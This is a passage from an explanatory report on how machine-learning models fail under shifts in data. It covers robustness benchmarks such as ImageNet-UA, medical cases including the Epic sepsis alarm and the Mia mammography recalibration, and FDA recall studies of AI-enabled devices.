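to this figure. Here γ′ is the largest average squared size of the unseen shift, b is the weight that the model gives to blood pressure, and C is the largest value that the unidentified coefficient could have. The sum appears because the true coefficient might have the opposite sign to the model's. With γ′ = 4 and C = 1, a model with b = 0.5 has a contribution of 4 × 1.5² = 9. A model that ignores blood pressure has a contribution of 4.

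Even the lowest achievable risk keeps rising in proportion to γ′ for large shifts in new directions, whereas it levels off as shifts get stronger in directions that varied during training. If nothing limits the hidden coefficients, the worst-case risk is infinite.

Kostin and colleagues therefore train a predictor that minimizes the new measure. When the possible unseen shift is large, the predictor gives no weight to the unseen directions. When the shift is small, the predictor uses some of the information in those directions, because it improves accuracy under ordinary conditions.

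A test of the idea used measurements of gene activity in single cells. The task was to predict the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined unaltered cells with cells in which researchers had switched off one of the three predictor genes. The test data contained different proportions of cells in which one of the other two was switched off. This gave 12 combinations of training and test data for each target gene.

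As the previous section reported, anchor regression and DRIG performed best only when every alteration was familiar, and otherwise did worse than ordinary least squares. They fell further behind the new predictor as the share of unfamiliar cells grew, and their errors rose as the alterations became stronger, while the new predictor's error stayed fairly stable. This stability is encouraging because real genes need not follow the linear model behind the theory. Users of the new predictor no longer have to observe every direction of change, but they must still declare limits on the size of the shift and of the hidden effects.

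### Attacks held out of training

ImageNet-UA, a set of tests for image classifiers, directly measures whether protection carries over. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models on a 100-category part of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks. Three alter pixels within a limit on the total or largest change. The others warp the image, alter it in the compressed JPEG format, or add fog, snow or a striped texture. In every case, the attacker searches for the most damaging version of the change. The snow attack adjusts the strength of individual snowflakes until the model makes a mistake, so light snow can be more harmful than heavy snow added at random.

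The researchers scored a model on six attacks that developers would not normally use in training, then averaged the scores. Each score is the model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of models trained against that attack, so a score of 100 means the model is as accurate as they are.

Ordinary training scored an average of 14.0 across the six attacks. The most common training method, which limits the change to each color value, raised the average to 42.3 at a limit of 4 steps. At a limit of 32 steps, the average fell to 31.8, although the score against the attack used in training rose from 72.1 to 88.1. A developer who looked only at the declared attack would have missed the loss of protection against the others.

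Training against changes with a limited sum of squares did better, reaching 50.7, though accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. Protection improved against most of the held-out attacks, including some that look nothing like pixel noise, but not against fog. Training against both kinds of pixel change took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9. Models trained on a particular attack scored above 80 against it, and often above 90, so a good deal of protection carried over, but much less than training on that attack would have given.

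Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper in 2023 to use all 1,000 ImageNet categories and 18 new attacks. In the table, "limited pixel changes" alter each color value by at most 4 steps. The last column gives the reported average accuracy under eight held-out attacks from the new set.

| Model | Ordinary images | Limited pixel changes | Held-out attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
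| ResNet-50, trained with a limit on each color value | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained with a limit on the sum of squares | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, not trained against attacks | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained with a limit on each color value | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, not trained against attacks | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

For ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 20 points and raised average accuracy on the held-out attacks by 8 to 12 points. Accuracy also varied widely between attacks. The version trained with a limit on the sum of squares correctly classified 39.7% of images under the JPEG attack but only 0.3% under an attack that covers the image with colored shapes. DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabeled images, reached 46.2% against the colored shapes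 without any training against attacks.

ConvNeXt-V2-large failed on every image under the limited pixel changes, yet it did better on the held-out attacks than either robust version of ResNet-50. A test of declared robustness can therefore rank models in the wrong order for undeclared attacks. Robust training can still be useful, since the robust ViT-base came close to DINOv2. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the variation penalty of Dai and colleagues on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Adding it to training against changes that people would hardly notice raised accuracy on the held-out attacks from 26.2% to 29.5%. The best model trained only against pixel changes reached 22.6%.

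These percentages do not predict how often a model will fail in a hospital, because an attacker picks the snowflakes most likely to fool the model on each picture, while a new scanner changes images without regard to the model's weaknesses.

### Stronger and weaker versions of a known shift

Models can perform poorly under a familiar type of change when its size is new. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to images of handwritten digits at ten increasing levels. They trained models on clean images and images with level 1 noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed for changes in conditions. For each method, they selected the three models that did best at level 4 and tested them at higher levels.

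With ordinary training, the selected ResNet-50 models were right 97.4% of the time at level 4, 84.0% at level 5 and 54.8% at level 6. With group DRO, the figures were 82.4%, 53.1% and 30.5%. Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the clean images and those with level 1 noise, so these failures do not contradict it. Even the best method shown for that network fell from 97.8% to 76.5%. Accuracy at the edge of the declared range may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy just beyond it. Li, Hong and colleagues traced some of the difference between models to which parts of the image each model used. Ordinary training favored small local details, which predicted the digit well until the noise destroyed them.

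Protection doesn't always extend to milder changes either. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on both upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than models trained only on upright ones. But training on strong noise did protect against weak noise. A developer who declares rotations of up to 80 degrees should therefore train and test at angles between 0 and 80 degrees as well as at 80.

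### Natural changes and new sites

Artificial noise and attacks are convenient because researchers can control them, but they may have little in common with the changes that systems encounter in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compares the two across 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, some synthetic and others from real variation, such as newly collected photographs.

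A more accurate model usually does better on new photographs too, so the researchers tested whether robust models did better than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, and most of the techniques tested gave no extra protection against natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

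Other benchmarks train models on data from several sources and test them on a source they have not seen. The best known is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020 to compare specialized training methods under the same rules. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialized methods. Part of the difficulty is that a developer has to choose a method's settings without data from the new source, and earlier comparisons had not always handled this choice in the same way. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which no specialized method consistently beat ordinary training on DomainBed or on WILDS, a 2021 collection of data from real applications.

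Some individual problems are exceptions, such as the intensive-care predictions by Duan and colleagues. There was reason to expect their method to work if the new region differed from the training regions in the same ways that those regions differed from one another. The benchmark results suggest that developers shouldn't expect such an improvement without checking for it on their own data.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether models that use only the causes of an outcome hold up better when conditions change, since other correlations can disappear. They used 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained one model on the features that plausibly influenced the outcome and another on all the available features. The model with all the features was more accurate in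 every task, both in the original setting and in the new one. Using only causal features also did not reduce the accuracy lost when the setting changed.

This is consistent with the theory behind causal methods, which guarantees protection against changes of any size to the other features. The changes between real settings were probably too small to make those features harmful. Similarly, in the laboratory example in the first section, the model with test results beat the age-only model unless testing fell sharply. A model protected against extreme shifts can therefore perform worse than an unprotected one when the shifts that occur are moderate.

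### Good averages that hide failures

In many benchmarks, the models that do best on the original data also do best on data from a new source, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". This suggests that developers can prepare for undeclared shifts simply by building more accurate models, but 2025 experiments by Salaudeen and colleagues at MIT show that an average can make this approach look safer than it is.

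Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the original hospital. At a new hospital, three quarters of the patients belong to a group for which A is right 78% of the time and B 80%. For the remaining quarter, A is right 98% of the time and B 85%. Overall, A is right for 83% of patients and B for about 81%, so A still looks better, although it is less accurate for the group that includes most of the patients.

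To look for such groups in real data, the MIT team trained between about 700 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the design, the settings and whether a model was pretrained. They recorded which cases from the new source each model got right. An algorithm called OODSelect then searched those cases for a subset on which models that were more accurate on the original data tended to be less accurate.

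Researchers trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the images, the models' accuracy on the old data and their accuracy on the new data had a correlation of 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs or an enlarged central chest area. Subsets with a negative correlation made up about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and 6% of a set of sketches.

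An algorithm that searches for failures will often find some by chance, so the team measured the final correlations with models that had played no part in choosing the subset. Random subsets still showed a strong positive correlation. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, team member Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations show only that models that do better on average tend to do worse on the selected cases, not that the best model does worst. This still affects how a hospital should test a model, because a good average on local patients can hide a large group for whom a model with a lower average would be better.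 OODSelect can find such a group only after someone has collected and labeled the local cases.

### What broad training data adds

Training on large, varied datasets has the best record against shifts that developers did not list. It was the main technique that helped with natural changes in the comparison by Taori and colleagues. Li, Hong and colleagues cite a 2022 study that reached a similar conclusion about CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on a huge collection of captioned images. CLIP was much more accurate on several altered versions of ImageNet than models with the same accuracy on the original images, and the study attributed this mainly to the variety of CLIP's training data.

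The ImageNet-UA results are consistent with this, though the size of the benefit has varied. In the earlier version, training on about a billion images raised one model's score only from 13.4 to 19.0, while AugMix, which randomly combines simple alterations of each training image, raised another model's from 13.2 to 23.2. In the 2023 version, DINOv2 had the best result. ConvNeXt-V2 also did better than the first ConvNeXt at every size tested. For the largest pair, ConvNeXt-V2 had 19.1% accuracy on the held-out attacks and ConvNeXt had 10.6%. ConvNeXt-V2 added pretraining on unlabeled images but also changed the network, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

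Broad training data can also complement protection against declared shifts. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined robust training with PixMix, a method that blends training images with other pictures. Accuracy on the held-out attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose by about two points, so developers don't always have to give up ordinary performance to gain wider protection.

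Broad data probably helps by including more kinds of change in training, without anyone having to name them. A collection of photographs from the web, for example, will include some taken in dim rooms, with old cameras or from unusual angles. If that explanation is right, the protection should be weaker for changes that are rare in the collection.

Li, Hong and colleagues found evidence of this when they adapted CLIP to handwritten digits by training only a final layer. The adapted model matched networks trained from scratch on clean images, but one version fell more than 40 points behind them at the lowest level of added noise. Pretrained models handled rotated digits much better, and under strong rotation they beat the networks trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that the random noise they used is rare in CLIP's training data, while rotation is more common, but they did not inspect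 the data to confirm this. Giving pretrained models some examples with the mildest noise sometimes made them far more robust to stronger noise, but this required knowing about the noise beforehand.

Pretraining on a larger collection did not always make models more robust, either. On bird photographs with added noise or reduced resolution, models pretrained on ImageNet were generally more robust than CLIP, and their advantage grew as the shift became stronger. The bird photographs came from ImageNet, so that smaller collection was closer to the task than CLIP's.

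The DINOv2 and CLIP results date from 2023, and newer models were trained on much more data, but later evidence still gives reasons for caution. In the 2025 chest X-ray experiments, which included pretrained models, better average performance was associated with worse results for some large groups. In the 2026 simulation by Kim and colleagues, the pretrained model TabPFN was much less accurate in the worst group than on average. Broad pretraining did not prevent either problem, though both findings concern groups within the data rather than new kinds of input.

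Developers who control what a model looks at can also change the objects themselves. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, designed patches that make objects easier for an existing classifier to recognize. They added the patches to ImageNet pictures, then applied 15 kinds of corruption that had not been used to train the classifier or the patches. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 31.7 points on average. In a simulator, a specially designed landing pad also helped a drone land more reliably in bad weather. The method suits objects whose appearance the developer can choose, such as landing pads and factory parts, but not hospital patients.

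## Medical AI systems that met changed conditions

Unlike researchers running an experiment, hospitals and screening programs don't choose the shifts their AI systems face. A few cases are documented in enough detail to show what the developers had tested, what changed and who noticed. The cases below involve a sepsis alarm, two breast-screening systems, an eye-screening system and several X-ray models.

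None of these cases concerns an FDA-authorized device in an American hospital. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, supplied the original sepsis alarm as part of that software, without FDA authorization. Mia, one of the breast-screening systems, carries the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union. Google studied its breast and eye systems in Britain and Thailand, where the FDA has no authority. The X-ray models were research projects. Recalls and adverse-event reports are a better source for FDA-authorized devices in American hospitals.

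### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had tested the model at three sites and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

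Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations there from December 2018 to October 2019. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they report an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations. It caught only 183 patients whose doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

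Much of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so a later score could "predict" a case that a doctor had already recognized.

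Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals, but did not think its analysis was wrong. The outcome had a new meaning at Michigan, which makes this a concept shift. The drop to 0.63 therefore does not show that Michigan's patients were unusual, since the inputs could have been the same as at Epic's test sites. Epic disputed the study and objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold for alerts, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different threshold would change the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC. Later studies elsewhere also found low AUCs. The average in the meta-analysis was 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

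This case counts as "described but omitted" under the hindsight test. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite a 2016 study of what happened when Medicare introduced new billing codes for sepsis. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality among these patients fell. The study was not about prediction models, but a developer who read it in 2018 could have written a usable list entry saying that hospitals may change how they bill for sepsis and that a model trained on billing data will then misjudge who has it.

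*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily sepsis alerts increased by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Some of that rise occurred because hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. But this can't account for all of it. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come to only 14% of the remaining patients, and two weeks later the share had reached 23%.

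Michigan's pause followed complaints from nurses. It is less clear whether the model's accuracy had fallen. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* describes the alerts as spurious, but the study of 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy. The study's researchers point out that even correct alerts can overwhelm staff, and that hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, a response that may not suit a patient with COVID-19. The doubling in the share of patients with alerts is consistent with the first section's view that the pandemic was a known kind of event, but of a size that nobody could have predicted.

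Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had retrained it. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 when run silently on the same patients. Because every site had retrained the model, the study can't show how much of the gain came from retraining.

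The hospitals still needed very different thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour, before any usable score. Epic's advice discloses this limitation but does not protect those patients. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version.

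### Breast screening after a software upgrade

Mia, from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, reads mammograms and gives each woman a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, Mia recommends recalling her for further tests. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and Mia could replace one of them.

Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia on the records of 55,916 women whom the local service had screened between 2016 and 2019. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on machines from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic model used in Aberdeen, the Selenia Dimensions. At its preset threshold of 0.11, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had recalled.

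Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a new machine raises them all without changing their order. Recall decisions can still change because the threshold is fixed. If a healthy woman's score rises past the threshold, from 0.08 to 0.15, Mia recalls her, even if every woman with cancer still scores higher.

Kheiron used some of the Aberdeen data to calculate a new threshold of 0.29. The researchers then plotted Mia's recall rate month by month and found a sudden jump on four of the five machines, at different dates. The information stored with each image showed that the cause was a change in Hologic's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% with the old software and between 24% and 39% with the new. Mia itself had not changed, and the recall rate of the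 first human reader had barely moved, so staff had no reason to suspect that the images were different.

The researchers then used a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new, and Mia's overall recall rate fell to 13.0%. Mia would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first reader, who recalled only 5.4% of the same women. The researchers used old images, so no patients were at risk.

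In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues from Kheiron and Imperial College London reproduced the pattern with other scanners and a simulated software update. They note that such updates can come at any time and are largely outside the AI developer's control.

The unfamiliar machine counts as "described but omitted". Researchers had reported in 2019 that a model for hip fractures depended on the make and model of the X-ray scanner, but the preset threshold made no allowance for a new model from a familiar manufacturer. A declaration like "tested on Hologic machines" would also have been too coarse, because it doesn't distinguish between one manufacturer's models. The software upgrade seems to belong in the same category, since an upgrade that alters the images affects the model just as a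 new scanner would. That case is less clear because the machine stayed the same, and a strict reader might require an earlier warning specifically about image-processing software.

A similar problem appeared in London soon afterward. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography system on past images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5%.

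The researchers then ran it at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. Staff did not see the results, so the system could not affect anyone's care. The system's threshold came from images taken around 2016. After about two weeks, the team carried out a planned review. At one screening service, the system recalled 11.3% of women and the first reader recalled 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The team had aimed for a gap of no more than two percentage points.

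Raising the threshold lowered the system's recall rate to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. The human recall rate was now 4.7% at both, so only one service had reached the target. The AUC was 0.98 throughout, which again showed that the system still ranked cases well but its threshold did not transfer.

Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes. The human readers had become more selective since 2016, and the mix of cases varied from week to week. Some sites had also moved to the Selenia Dimensions, the model of mammography machine used in Aberdeen. In the older images, the system had recalled 10.9% of women scanned with this machine, compared with 6.3% of those scanned with its predecessor.

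The machine is again classed as "described but omitted", with less doubt this time because the Aberdeen results had appeared earlier in 2023. However, "omitted" applies only to the threshold. The researchers expected some kind of drift and caught it within weeks through their scheduled review, without having to predict the cause.

Aberdeen also took precautions when it used a newer version of Mia on current patients from February to October 2023. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that the service postponed all changes to its mammography machines during the study because of the earlier findings. Kheiron advised recalibrating Mia beforehand, but there was no time to arrange it, so the researchers kept thresholds from the older data. At the setting in use, Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared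 with 13.0% in the earlier study.

The failure that did occur came from an old coding error unrelated to the scanners. The error ended a staff member's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never reached Mia. These women still had the usual two human readers. But among the 10,889 women whose images Mia read, it led to the discovery of 11 cancers that the usual readings had missed. At the same rate, it might have found another four or five among the women whose images it never received.

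De Vries and colleagues call the error unanticipated, and it is reasonable to classify it provisionally as "described nowhere". The affected women had much the same rate of cancer as the others, so the mix of cases reaching Mia probably did not change. The images took a different path from the one they took in testing. A guarantee about Mia's accuracy could have held for every image it read without helping these women.

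### Eye photographs from Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment helps. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists, so a program that grades photographs of the eye could relieve the shortage. Google developed one and tested it on images from the country's national screening program. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), it missed fewer cases than the human graders and raised slightly more false alarms.

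That test used 25,326 "gradable" images. A photograph can be too dark or blurred to grade, and the test could not show how often that would happen in an ordinary clinic. Suppose a model receives one photograph from each of 100 patients, rejects 20, and grades 95% of the rest correctly. It gives a correct answer for only 76 patients, and the clinic has to find another way to examine the 20 whose photographs were rejected. The accuracy figure leaves out rejected photographs, so it would be the same whether the model rejected one or 50.

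Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system in use at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. They found that the model's standards for image quality did not match the photographs that clinics with limited resources could produce. Conditions in the clinics affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. The researchers recommend such fieldwork alongside accuracy tests before a system is widely used.

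The model's accuracy seems to have held up better than its fit with the clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later study in the Thai program, in which the system screened patients during their visits. Its positive results were correct 79.2% of the time and its negative results 95.5%, compared with 75.6% and 92.4% for retina specialists who reviewed the same cases. The researchers still caution that any large-scale rollout of such a system must account for the clinics' surroundings and working routines.

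The quality threshold is evidence that Google's developers had anticipated poor photographs. It also offered some protection, since refusing to grade a bad image is safer than guessing. But the developers had apparently not settled how many refusals a clinic could cope with. A declaration needs such a limit, and this limit was missing, so the verdict is "described but omitted".

### X-ray models tied to their hospitals

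In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the networks did poorly on images from outside hospitals where pneumonia was more or less common, even when the training data came from several hospitals with different pneumonia rates.

Pooling data from several hospitals can create a shortcut, even though it seems like a safeguard. Suppose two hospitals each contribute X-rays from 100 patients, of whom 30 have pneumonia at the first hospital and two at the second. A network that can tell the hospitals apart, perhaps from the look of the scanner's images, could give every patient at the first a high score and every patient at the second a low one. Its AUC on the pooled data would be 0.76, though it had learned nothing about lungs. At a third hospital, where all the images look equally unfamiliar to the network,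 its AUC might be 0.5, no better than chance.

Real networks may combine such a shortcut with genuine signs of disease, which makes the shortcut harder to notice. The 2019 hip-fracture model, for example, received only X-ray images, but it had learned to detect the scanner's brand and model and the date of the order, and it relied heavily on them. When Badgeley and colleagues compared patients matched on these factors, the model's performance dropped significantly. Their tests revealed the weakness before a hospital's change of scanner did.

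Under the hindsight test, the verdict on an oversight depends on whether anyone had published it when the model was built. Differences in disease rates between hospitals were already known in 2018. The risk that a network uses the scanner as a substitute for the diagnosis is more specific, and the studies that Finlayson and colleagues cite for it date from 2018 and 2019. "Described nowhere" may therefore be right for the earliest of these models, unless someone finds an older warning, but it would be wrong for an X-ray model built today. As a result, the share of failures that count as unforeseen depends partly on how well developers report what goes wrong.

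### How many of these failures a checklist would have named

Finlayson and colleagues offer a checklist of 14 questions in a July 2021 letter. Three concern technology, such as new scanners or new records software. Six concern the patients and the setting, including new treatments, seasonal disease and "black swan" events. Five concern behavior, such as new billing incentives or doctors who come to rely too much on the AI. They note that the list is not exhaustive.

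The table matches each failure to the closest question and lists what else a developer would have needed to know to declare the shift.

| Failure | Closest question on the checklist | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model tested against a clinical definition | Have disease names or definitions changed? | Which definition each hospital will use |
| Surge of sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | Has a new disease or other unexpected event occurred? | Which disease, when, and how many more alerts |
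| Mammography machines and software | Are there new types of device supplying the data? | Whether an upgrade counts, and how far scores will move |
| Eye photographs in Thai clinics | Is the model in a new kind of clinical setting? | How many photographs the model will reject |
| Pneumonia models at outside hospitals | Has the disease become more or less common? | Which features of the image stand in for the hospital |
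| Computer sessions that timed out in Aberdeen | Is there new software or infrastructure? | Almost everything, since the fault was an old one |

Most of the failures, and many others in the supplement to the letter, had ordinary causes such as a new hospital or new software. A model that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital for poorer patients. A Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% in a trial across several hospitals. When one intensive-care unit switched to different records software, a model that predicted deaths suddenly got worse because the new software stored the same measurements in a slightly different form.

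This good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list will naturally cover the failures that inspired it. The letter opens with the pause at Michigan, and its examples include the pneumonia and hip-fracture models. Failures that came after the letter are a fairer test, and the table has two that clearly did, the London part of the mammography row and the timed-out sessions. The checklist's first question would have caught the new machines in London. Its question about new infrastructure would probably have missed the timeout, because nothing in Aberdeen's computer system was new. Two cases are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that a list can identify familiar causes in new places and still miss a fault that nobody has met before.

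The "black swan" question is a reminder for hospitals to watch for surprises, and the letter sensibly recommends monitoring the model and making it easy for clinicians to report problems. But the question doesn't specify what changes, so a developer can't build a robustness set from it, and it is too vague to count under the hindsight test.

### Whether everything looks foreseeable afterward

Someone who knows how a system failed can always find a category that fits. "A new clinical setting" covers poor lighting, slow internet connections, unusual patients and overworked nurses, so it could include almost any failure. A critic could therefore argue that the verdicts above mostly reflect the ingenuity of whoever assigned the categories. Familiar causes are also overrepresented in the published record, since researchers are more likely to look for a scanner problem when earlier papers have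 described one.

The hindsight test answers part of this objection because it requires an earlier, specific description. The verdict on the London machines easily meets that standard, since the warning concerned the same machine and the same kind of error. The verdicts on the sepsis definition and the software upgrade depend on an inference from a related finding, and a reader who rejects that inference will count more failures as unforeseen.

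One can also accept much of the objection and reply that a category of change can be foreseeable even when its timing, size and form are not. By 2019, a developer could have known that a scanner change might disrupt an image model. It was much harder to foresee that a routine upgrade would roughly triple Mia's recall rate, that it would reach the Aberdeen machines on different dates, or that human readers would carry on as before.

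Even a close precedent is a poor guide to how large the next shift will be. Google's system recalled about 1.7 times as many women on the newer Hologic machine as on the older one. A developer who declared that figure as the limit for any change to a mammography machine would have set it too low for Aberdeen, where the recall rate rose by a larger factor even though the machine stayed the same. A threefold limit would have covered both cases, but neither study shows that the next upgrade will stay below it.

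Knowing the category was still useful because some precautions don't require a limit. London scheduled an early review, and Aberdeen froze its equipment. Neither precaution could guarantee a maximum error, and a freeze is temporary because a screening service must eventually replace or upgrade its machines. Aberdeen's freeze covered about seven months and had no effect on the timeout, which was already in the computer system when the freeze began.

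## What recalls and adverse-event reports reveal

A few well-documented cases can show that undeclared shifts cause failures, but not how often. To find that out, someone would have to count all the failures of medical AI and work out what share came from undeclared shifts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale, keeps two public databases that might seem to hold the answer, one of recalls and one of adverse-event reports, which describe deaths, injuries and malfunctions.

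In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that the FDA considers in violation of the law. Most recalls are voluntary, and a recalled device may stay in use after a repair.

### What the recall studies counted

Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new trial on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices.

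The 43.4% is a share of recall events, while only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. Part of the early peak may also be explained by how recently some devices were cleared. A device cleared in December 2023 had been on the market for less than a year at the time of the search, so any recall found for it had to fall within its first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of comparable devices without it would be.

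Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study (17 of 218) and 2.6% for devices with one (13 of 505). It was 7.2% for the remaining 180 devices, for which the FDA's documents did not show whether there had been a study.

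The totals differ partly because the two groups counted different things. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so a fault that affected three devices produced three events. Ren and colleagues counted each device once, however many recalls it had. A percentage of recall events can largely reflect a few products that were recalled many times. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 113 recalls of 40 devices, including 27 recalls of a single device.

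The groups also differed in how they handled documents that didn't make clear whether a device had been validated. Ren and colleagues had a separate category for these, while Lee and colleagues sorted devices only into those with no validation, a test on past data or a prospective trial. Ren and colleagues took their recall data from an earlier dataset, which Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Lee and colleagues searched about three months after that dataset ends, which may explain some of the gap between 43 and 60 recalled devices.

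### Why the link with validation is hard to interpret

Neither study shows that validation prevents recalls, because companies choose whether to run a clinical study, and those that do may differ in other ways, such as testing their software more carefully. Recall rates also varied by kind of device, at 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% for standalone software. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a reported clinical study, the hardware accounts for part of the difference in recall rates between devices with and without one.

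Unlike Lee and colleagues, Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, and the difference shrank. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, their model estimates a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The second figure is a third higher, whereas the raw rates differed threefold. The 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, are 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, so they overlap almost completely. The model is also designed to pull weak effects toward zero, so it could understate a real benefit of clinical studies.

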